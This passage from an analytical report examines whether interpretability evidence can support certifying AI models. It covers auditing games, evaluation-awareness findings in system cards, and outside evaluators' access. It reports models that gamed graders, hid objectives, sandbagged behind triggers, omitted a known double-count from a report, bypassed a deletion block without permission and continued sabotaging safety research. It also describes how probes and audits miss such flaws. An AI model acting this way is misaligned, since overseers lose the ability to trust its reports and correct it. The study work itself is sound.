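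Null controls, such as running the same search on an untrained copy of the model, are the strongest protection against a method that finds mechanisms everywhere. That control exposes the problem that Sutter and colleagues found. But an untrained copy can be too easy a comparison, because any trained model may contain structure that a random one lacks. A model with similar training but without the claimed mechanism would be a harder test, if the certifier could get one. No null control would help in the XOR case, because both accounts describe real structure in the network.

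*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes these checks more exact. It recommends reporting how stable features are across random seeds and comparing autoencoders with other methods. It also recommends testing whether removing a feature removes the behaviour, whether activating the feature alone produces the behaviour, and whether the feature affects anything else. Neither these checks nor Asiaee's intervals remove the underlying ambiguity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* advises researchers to present an autoencoder's features as one valid decomposition of a model rather than the true one.

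These remedies could make a verdict about a specified intervention reproducible enough to certify. They help much less with a claim such as "the model decides by this mechanism", because a competing account may pass the same checks. If two teams reach different verdicts under a plan they both accepted, the certifier should withhold the certificate and publish both results. Averaging the scores would hide the disagreement that the second examination was meant to detect.

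## Whether internal evidence finds misalignment that testing misses

Two examiners who agree that a model is sound may both have missed the same flaw. To learn how often this happens, researchers need models with known flaws. In an auditing game, one group trains a flaw into a model, and investigators try to find it without being told what it is.

Marks and colleagues ran an early game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to hack its rewards, earning high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring, and then trained it to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective. This is encouraging but hard to generalise, because the teams were all looking for one flaw in one model. The result also doesn't show how much internal evidence helped, since investigators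 who can read a model's activations can also question it.

The same study introduced user persona sampling, in which the investigator makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to hide something when it answers as an assistant may still reveal it when it writes as someone else. The technique does not use the model's internals.

### Fifty-six models with planted flaws

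AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI investigator, so that researchers can run the same search thousands of times. Sheshadri and colleagues, most of them from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, gave each copy of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. They taught each behaviour using either chat transcripts that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They also trained each copy, mildly or strongly, not to confess. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

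The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the model it was examining, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts on each model with each tool. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

| Extra tool | Kind of evidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Behavioural | 35.5% |
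| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | Behavioural | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with prompts from a helper model | Behavioural | 53.2% |
| Dictating the start of the answer, with prompts from a helper model | Behavioural | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | Behavioural | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

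The three best tools are all behavioural. They require more than an ordinary chat window, but they don't require reading the model's activations. Without a helper model to write varied prompts, the three tools did no better than plain chat.

Sheshadri and colleagues tried five white-box tools, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's activations in words). The tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from transcripts and had the same milder training. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

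In one group of models, the investigator found a hidden hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with plain chat and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. It succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with each of two behavioural tools, so finding the flaw did not require internal evidence. No white-box tool helped it find the habit of praising Anthropic's researchers, but making the model write the user's messages exposed the habit in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. The model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed that clue.

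The investigator was part of the problem. One model cheated at programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. The autoencoder surfaced a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. It also followed false leads because models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have. A skilled human might get more from the same readings, but might also write better prompts.

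AuditBench cannot show how often a method wrongly flags a model that has no flaw, because every one of its models has a planted flaw. A certifier, by contrast, would not know in advance whether a model had one.

### A game with sound models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a game run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and two partners that did include sound models. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger. The other three performed as well as they could, although two had harmless oddities, such as switching languages in the middle of an argument. The investigators had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, then 80 more in which they could also train the models.

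| Model | Truth | Stated chance of underperformance, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on one kind of hacking task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the investigators classified one of the five models correctly. The only model they were confident in deploying, Cedar, was one of the two that underperformed. With training, they classified two correctly. The rules rewarded extreme answers, so the figures probably overstate the investigators' confidence, but the errors were real. Yew was a copy of the small model the investigators used as a trusted reference, with added layers that did nothing. They expected a more capable model, so they found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

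Cedar is the clearest case in these games of internal evidence revealing what testing missed. The investigators found nothing suspicious in its transcripts, and prompting did not expose it. They had also trained probes on the difference between a model's activations when it follows an instruction to be honest and when it follows one to be dishonest. The probes gave Cedar much higher scores than the reference model across many tasks, and no other model scored higher so consistently. Later analysis confirmed that Cedar's scores were lower when the trigger unlocked its full ability.

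The investigators saw these scores at the time but did not trust them enough to act. They had some reason for caution, because the probes also reacted to harmless habits in Baobab and Oak. On Oak, the probes missed the real underperformance. The investigators avoided relying on them there because they had told Oak to underperform and found that the probe's score did not rise. A certifier could use the same check to identify a broken probe without knowing whether the model is hiding something.

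The most effective method was to train a model on a single correct answer and test it again. This sharply raised Cedar's scores. The investigators ran out of time to try it on Oak, whose score on the hacking tasks would have risen by about 35 percentage points. The method also raised Baobab's score on science questions by 10 points, so the investigators continued to suspect a sound model. This evidence is behavioural, but collecting it requires permission to change the model's weights.

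Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including five from an easier practice game, and one team of investigators are too few to estimate a detection rate. In the practice game, transcript analysis caught one of the two underperforming models and raised no false alarms, so the poor result in the main game is partly due to its designers' efforts to make it difficult.

### What Anthropic has found inside its own models

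Nobody has a complete, confirmed list of a commercial model's misaligned behaviors to check findings against. The best public record of internal evidence about such models is in Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its releases. The 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* was the first to use tools from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that tries to work out how a network computes its answers.

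Much of this work concerns models that recognise when they are being tested. Sometimes a model's behaviour makes this clear. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking a web-research test and decrypted the answers. Recognition is harder to detect when it leaves no trace in the transcript.

When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's representation of being tested, misconduct rose modestly, mainly in cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the business deploying the model. Other evaluations changed little. Anthropic offered two explanations. Real users might get more harmful help than the tests suggest, or the model might recognise misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test, which it would also do in real use. Mowshowitz says it should not be hard to find out which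 is right, since one could check whether the same representation is active during genuine attempts at misuse.

He also reports that the suppression made the model mention being tested less often, but did much less to reduce how often it recognized a test without saying so. The true effect on behavior could therefore be larger than the measured one. The fictional certificate for the payments agent had the same weakness. In the card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported a slightly larger effect on deception and important omissions than in earlier models, but still called it modest.

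Researchers have used interventions to study other causes of misconduct. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, records that steering the model towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common and steering it towards negative ones made them less common, which few people would have guessed from transcripts. Anthropic found that the later Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal, and that its internals indicated awareness that the actions were transgressive.

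Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives the most detailed examples. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into short English descriptions. An investigator built on Claude looked for places where these descriptions did not match the model's visible reasoning. In one task, Opus 5 was auditing expenses and found that two rules would count the same receipt twice. Its visible reasoning contained a plan to include both charges and mention the overlap. The descriptions at that point included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nothing in the task mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total and did not mention the overlap.

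In another task, a policy block stopped Opus 5 from deleting records, and the model used a workaround without asking. The decoded descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as having already approved the deletion, but the user had not.

A careful reader of the transcripts could have caught both failures. The report omitted a note that the model had planned to write, and the deletion went ahead despite the block. The internal evidence suggests why the failures happened, which matters for fixing them because a model that wrongly represents permission as given needs different training from one that disregards the lack of permission.

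These findings were not meant to measure how much misconduct testing misses. The investigator mostly examined an early version of Opus 5, and only transcripts that behavioural monitors had already flagged. The descriptions come from a trained model that can make things up, and Anthropic does not report altering the activations to test whether the supposed thoughts about a grader affected the answer. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of an earlier card, objects that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. For Opus 5, however, humans did review the output.

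Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Opus 5 without using internal evidence. It had a model grade 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, and the grader rated 18 as at least slightly concerning. In 16 of these, Opus 5 had noticed a way to score more points but declined to use it because that would amount to gaming the test. Anthropic saw no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results. This is only mildly reassuring, because the investigators in Taylor and colleagues' game also came to trust Cedar by reading transcripts.

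### From findings to a risk rating

Anthropic has since turned its internal readings into a score. A judge rates each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means the readings connect the model's recognition that it is being tested to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects the results. The share of transcripts scoring at least 6 was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the still newer Mythos 5.2.

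These numbers are large, and cheema complains that nobody outside the company can tell what to do with them. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test is a serious problem for a certifier, while one that games the scoring is a different problem and may even look worse in testing than in real use. Suppressing the recognition and measuring how the behaviour changes would help separate the two.

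Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low when it released Opus 5. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, raised the rating to low. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the models' behavior led to the higher rating. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at low.

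The internal findings have little outside confirmation. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, among the outside evaluators that examined the model before release. But METR (2026) tested whether the model would speed up AI research and explicitly did not assess whether it has particular alignment properties, so its evaluation does not support the company's claims about alignment.

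AISI tested Opus 5 for misalignment using its outputs and written reasoning. In one experiment, AISI started the model partway through a task in which it appeared to have begun sabotaging safety research. Opus 5 continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 cases, or 0.1%, compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5, so behavioural testing can evidently find large differences between models. AISI also found that Opus 5 could tell records of real use from synthetic imitations 95% of the time when shown the two together. It warned that models may act on such recognition without mentioning it, so good results might not carry over to real use. This agrees with Anthropic's internal findings, but an outside team would have to repeat the work on the activations to check them.

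This report has no confirmed example of OpenAI or Google DeepMind relying on comparable evidence in a release decision, though either may have done so. Both companies have published interpretability research, but that does not show that they used it to decide whether to release a product. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, used sparse autoencoders to find features linked to problematic behaviour.

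### Nanda's doubts

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, does not expect current lines of research to make interpretability evidence highly reliable for superintelligent systems. He gives his reasons in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), written in a personal capacity. Interpretability methods make errors, and researchers have no ground truth to measure those errors against. Showing that a model contains no deception is especially hard, because researchers may have looked in the wrong place. Nanda doesn't think behavioural methods are highly reliable either, but he objects that people who see interpretability as the only reliable route have held behavioural methods to a stricter standard. He recommends using both in a portfolio of defences.

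The strongest reply is that internal evidence could eventually let a certifier draw conclusions about prompts nobody has tried, which testing can never do. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that developers can discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, only by trying it. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and list the dangerous knowledge it has. This is a hope about future tools, while Nanda's argument is about existing approaches, so both could be right. For a certificate issued today, Nanda's argument is stronger, because AuditBench's white-box tools often failed to find a flaw that was certainly there.

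His argument is less damaging to certification than his title suggests, because an insurer can still price an imperfect search if its detection rate is known. The argument does rule out, at least for now, a certificate stating that a model has no hidden aims.

One commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* raises a problem directly relevant to certificates. A developer may need to convince other people that it has found a deceptive model, and the commenter doubts that evidence other than the model's behaviour would persuade them. Taylor and colleagues' investigators had correct probe scores for Cedar but were not convinced themselves.

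Nanda has become more enthusiastic about simple tools but has not changed his mind about guarantees. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes". According to his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision, a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking, is "probably dead". *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that by December 2025 his team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now favours problems where researchers can use today's models to check whether a method works. One of his examples is Anthropic's study of test recognition in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than more complicated methods.

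### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 5% of models have a hidden flaw, and that a test catches 60% of flawed models and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models:

| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Fail | 30 | 95 | 125 |

A model that passes has a 20 ÷ 875 chance of being misaligned, or about 2.3%, which is roughly half the rate before testing. A model that fails has a 30 ÷ 125 chance, or 24%, so a certifier who announced that every failing model was misaligned would be wrong about 76% of them.

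In general, if p is the share of flawed models, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate:

chance of a flaw after a pass = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Most of the value of a pass comes from the detection rate. Here is the result for several rates, keeping the other two figures at 5% and 10%:

| Detection rate | Where the rate comes from | Chance of a flaw after a pass |
|---|---|---|
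| 22% | AuditBench's hardest models, average of all tools | 4.4% |
| 58% | AuditBench's best tool, all models | 2.4% |
| 87% | The same tool on the easiest models | 0.8% |
| 95% | Hypothetical | 0.3% |

The AuditBench rates are generous because the investigator had ten guesses. AuditBench did not measure a false-alarm rate, so the 10% is an assumption. The 5% share of flawed models is also assumed, and the results depend heavily on it. If 20% of models were flawed, a model that passed the test that catches 60% would still have a 10% chance of being flawed.

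The calculation also shows that internal evidence is worth its cost only if it catches flaws that behavioural testing misses. Suppose a certifier uses the behavioural test that catches 60% of flaws, adds an internal test with an independent 10% false alarm rate, and certifies only models that pass both. If the internal test catches 60% of the flaws that the behavioural test missed, the chance that a certified model has a flaw falls from 2.3% to 1.0%. If it catches only flaws that the behavioural test already caught, the chance rises slightly to 2.5%, because the extra false alarms remove sound models from the pool that passes.

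A certifier should therefore advertise how often an internal tool succeeds where good behavioural testing has failed, rather than the tool's own success rate. In AuditBench's example of hostility to AI regulation, the autoencoder added little because better prompting found the same thing. The probes did add something for Cedar. No published study has measured this rate across enough models, including sound ones, for a certifier to put it on a certificate.

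### Why rates from planted flaws may not carry over

A detection rate measured on planted flaws applies to a real model only if the real model's flaws are about as hard to find. In AuditBench, the success rate averaged across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours and started from the same Llama model, differing only in how they were trained. Nobody knows which kind of training, if either, produces flaws like those that might arise by accident in a commercial model.

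Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow extra training changes a small and readable part of a model's internals. An aim that developed gradually throughout training might be spread much more widely. This matters most for white-box tools, which may be detecting traces of that extra training. The sandbagging game has a similar problem, because one correct example may unlock a model with a planted trigger more easily than a model that underperforms to pursue an aim.

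The models that Taylor and colleagues tested could be unusually hard to find, because they were trained directly to underperform and had no need to reason about it in writing. A real model that worked out a plan to underperform might leave that plan in its written reasoning. Detection rates could also fall sharply if a model or its developer is optimised to pass the test.

Investigators in a game also know that someone has probably planted something, so they keep looking. A certifier who had examined 40 sound models in a row might give up sooner on the next one, or might have learned to dismiss weak signals like the one from Cedar's probes.

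Even if planted flaws are realistic, their number limits what a test can show. To show with 95% confidence that a method catches at least 95% of flaws, a certifier would have to test it on 59 flaws and catch every one, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. The flaws would also have to be drawn independently from the kinds that occur in practice. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, and its designers chose all 14.

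Certifiers could test their methods on accidental flaws, which nobody designed for an experiment, as well as planted ones. When a model's misconduct comes to light after release, as happened with the models that broke into outside companies, its developer still has the weights. The developer could give certifiers such models alongside others with no known misconduct, without saying which are which, and see whether the method that would have supported a certificate identifies the ones that misbehaved. There are few such models so far, and certifiers may already have read about them in the news.

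## What access certifiers get, and how long their findings hold

A certifier can suppress a mechanism in a model, or train the model on one correct answer, only if the developer provides the means, which outsiders have seldom had. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that most third-party assessments relied on public information and publicly accessible products. OpenAI let a few outside researchers work on its premises for short periods that summer, and in the autumn both Anthropic and OpenAI announced formal programmes for outside evaluators to work inside the company. The terms of these programmes show roughly what access a certifier could get today.

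### What an examination needs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need to do more than send inputs and read outputs. With access to the weights and activations, auditors can mount stronger attacks on a model, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning code, documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. These help auditors scrutinise how the company built the model and choose better tests.

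For the fictional certificate on the payments agent, the certifier would need:

- The weights, or a connection through which it can read and change activations. Without one of these it cannot run the suppression experiment at all. Permission to fine-tune is a separate matter, and a valuable one, because fine-tuning was the most effective method in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game.
- Checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. An untrained copy serves as a control, and later copies can show when a habit appeared.
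- Training data. The certifier could check whether training rewarded the misconduct in question, and whether the model had already seen the test scenarios.
- Compute. With 1,000 scenarios each for the unaltered model, the suppressed model and a random-direction control, one team needs 3,000 runs. A second team's repetition brings the total to 6,000.
- Interviews with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". METR used interviews in its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, along with internal documents and written answers.
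- The right to publish, including when the model fails. Otherwise the developer could bury the result and try another certifier.

The certifier also has to know that the model it examined is the one customers use.

### The terms in late 2026

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes this as the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge.

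OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. The details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the passages of OpenAI's post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator and host | Subject | Staff and time | Access | Redaction and publication |
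|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff, from October 2026 | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
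| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a planned study of its monitors | Two assessments | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI's general rule: publication after it redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, plus selected tests and safety documents | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
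| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, mainly during training | Continuing collaboration | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

The publication terms have improved quickly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. Anthropic has now given up its veto. Apollo and Transluce can both explain how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will list the access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. A certifier could work under rules like these, because if a redaction removed the evidence for a verdict, the certifier could withhold the certificate and give the reason.

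Information from staff is harder to use. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal.

None of this gives certifiers the access they would need to certify a model's internals. The quoted terms for Apollo and METR, and Transluce's own terms, cover models, checkpoints and written reasoning, but do not mention activations. METR has much wider access at Anthropic, but that access excludes model architecture, which could seriously hinder interpretability work. An examiner who does not know how a network's parts connect cannot easily choose where to intervene, and would probably have to rely on the developer's tools. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears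 leaks, since evaluators may also work for its competitors, but generally tries to share architectural details when the need is strong enough. Brundage and colleagues expect white-box access to all of a company's models only at AAL-3, a level they consider not yet feasible.

There is also no second team. Each evaluator has a different assignment, so nobody is due to repeat another's examination.

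### What critics object to

Most of the criticism concerns OpenAI, because in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable. Von Arx complains that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual assessors and chooses which staff they can speak to. Mother Jones also found a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

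OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome a voluntary programme with credible partners while making clear that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

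Slack is probably the least important omission for a certificate about one mechanism. A certifier needs activations to measure the effect of suppressing test awareness, but it doesn't need to read anyone's messages. Slack matters more to an auditor of the whole company, who needs to know about versions and incidents nobody has mentioned.

Interviews may be less useful than the written terms suggest. OpenAI fired three safety employees around the start of October. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* quotes one of them, Tomek Korbak, as saying that his managers blamed how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

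Anthropic's critics worry more about the size of METR's team. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it accepts that the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs responds, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that banks get whole teams with decades of established process behind them. Six people might still be enough to examine a few narrow claims properly.

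Certifiers can be short of time as well as staff. The three researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

### Goodfire inside OpenAI

Goodfire's engagement with OpenAI looks most like the proposal for certificates based on interpretability. Goodfire, an outside interpretability company, is sending researchers into OpenAI to analyse the internals of unreleased models. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, reports that the researchers will have access to internal signals from training and will look for problems that conventional monitoring may miss. Goodfire calls this work model forensics.

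The arrangement is not certification, and neither company claims that it is. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz says the arrangement resembles contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. OpenAI is plainly the client, but how much control it has over the work is unclear. If it does control the work, the arrangement is only a first-party check in ISO/IEC's terms.

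The announced terms lack several other parts of certification, including a pass mark and a written claim for Goodfire to confirm or reject. Goodfire plans to publish what it learns as the work proceeds, so it could publish an interesting discovery and omit an inconclusive search, whereas a certifier would have to report both. The announcements also do not mention a measured detection rate, without which a report that Goodfire had found nothing wrong would be hard to interpret.

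Goodfire will also help to fix what it finds, which complicates any later certification of the same model. If Goodfire were the certifier, it would be judging a model it had helped to improve. Its tools might also have become less reliable on that model. Suppose a probe detects deception during training, and OpenAI keeps changing the training until the probe no longer detects any. The model may have become more honest, or it may have come to represent deception in a way the probe misses. To tell which, the certifier would need a tool that OpenAI had not used in training.

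An engagement like this could still help prepare for certification. If Goodfire found a mechanism behind some misconduct, OpenAI could write a precise claim about it and give another team the same access to test that claim. The engagement already shows that a leading developer will give an outside company access to its models' internals, at least when that company is working for the developer. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire, so a less familiar firm might not get the same access.

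As of 28 November 2026, no findings were known from the four OpenAI assessments or from METR's new team at Anthropic, and Transluce had not started.

### Testing a model without taking it away

Developers have good reasons to keep their weights on their own systems. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key to public models, and in the second, attackers probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a certifier that stored the weights of several frontier models would be a much more attractive target.

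The simplest protection is to bring the examiner to the model. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot between 21 July and 11 August 2026. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, both had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Anthropic also restricts access within METR. Clubic reports that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

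Certifiers can test a model of any size at the developer's site, because nobody has to move the model. But the developer owns the computers and can watch the certifiers develop the test, so it might learn enough to train a later model to pass.

A remote interface gives the certifier somewhat more independence. The certifier writes an experiment specifying which activations to change and which results to return, and the developer's servers run it and send back only those results. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a system of this kind, which researchers have used on the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. That model's weights are public, so this use shows that remote interventions work on a large model, but not that they would keep a private model's weights secret. A developer would probably limit how many activations a certifier could download,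 since activations might help a rival copy the model. A strict limit would make it hard to train a sparse autoencoder, which needs a great many activations.

A remote examiner also cannot be sure which model is answering. Secure hardware addresses this. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that the computer's owner cannot read or alter, and can sign a record of what ran there. The certifier's tests and the developer's weights go in, and only the agreed results come out. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl et al., 2025) describes a prototype that runs ordinary benchmarks on Llama 3.1, a family of open-weight models. A certifier would need a similar system that supports interventions on a frontier model, which runs across many chips, and both sides would have to trust the chips' manufacturer.

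Cryptographic proofs remove most of the need for that trust. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each run, the developer then proves that the committed weights gave the stated output. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) report in *zkLLM* that they produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 6,000 runs would take 1,500 hours, or about two months on one machine. That assumes one proof per scenario, but an agent handling payments would run the model many times in a single task.

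A proof or a signed record establishes only that the computation ran as described. The test could still be a poor one. For now, on-site work is the only one of these methods a certifier could use on a leading developer's secret model without first solving an engineering problem.

### When a certificate should lapse

Even a certifier with perfect access examines only one version of a model, and developers replace versions quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September. An examination as long as Apollo's four-month pilot could end after the developer has released the model's successor.

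Some internal findings do carry over from one version of a model to the next. Hua and colleagues derived their steering direction before giving their model extra training, and it still worked afterwards. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 7B and models fine-tuned from it used mostly the same circuit to track which object was in which box. Sparse autoencoders carry over less consistently. *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested autoencoders trained on a model before or after chat training on the other version. They transferred well for Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B but not for Gemma 2B.

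These models are small, and most of the behaviour was harmless. None of the results covers transfer to a newly trained model with a different architecture, where a direction found in the old model's activations might not correspond to anything.

A mechanism can persist while its effect on behaviour changes. Suppressing test awareness had a slightly larger effect on deception in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for. The 0.8-point rise in misconduct recorded on the payments agent's certificate could become 3 points after more training, even if the certifier's direction still suppressed test awareness perfectly. Reusing a tool that still works makes the next examination cheaper, but the certifier has to measure the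 effect again.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to include the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. For the payments agent, the certificate could name these events:

| Event | What becomes doubtful | What the certifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the weights | The size of the measured effect | Checks that suppression still works, then repeats the main experiment |
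| A new architecture or a newly trained model | Everything on the certificate | Starts again, including the search for the mechanism |
| A new tool, higher payment limit or looser filter | Whether the scenarios resemble real work | Writes new scenarios and repeats the experiment |
| Training on the certifier's scenarios or probe | Whether a pass means anything | Replaces them before any retest |
| Serious misconduct in use | The claim, or its relevance | Suspends the certificate and investigates |
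| A better method finds a second copy of the test signal | Whether suppression was complete | Repeats the experiment with both copies suppressed |
| A fixed date, perhaps six months on | Changes nobody reported | Lets the certificate expire |

The strict rule on weights will annoy developers, who may consider a small update trivial. But a retest cannot be much smaller than the original examination. With 250 scenarios per condition instead of 1,000, the same misconduct rates would give a 95% interval of about −1.3 to 2.9 points. The upper end exceeds the agent's 2-point limit, so the agent would fail only because the sample was small. Automating the experiment would help more than reducing the number of scenarios.

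Frequent retests also give a bad model more chances to pass. A version whose true rise was exactly 2 points would pass about 2.5% of the time. If a developer released 12 such versions in a year, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.975¹², or about 26%. The certifier should publish the whole series of results, because one narrow pass after several failures is much weaker evidence than a steady record of passes.

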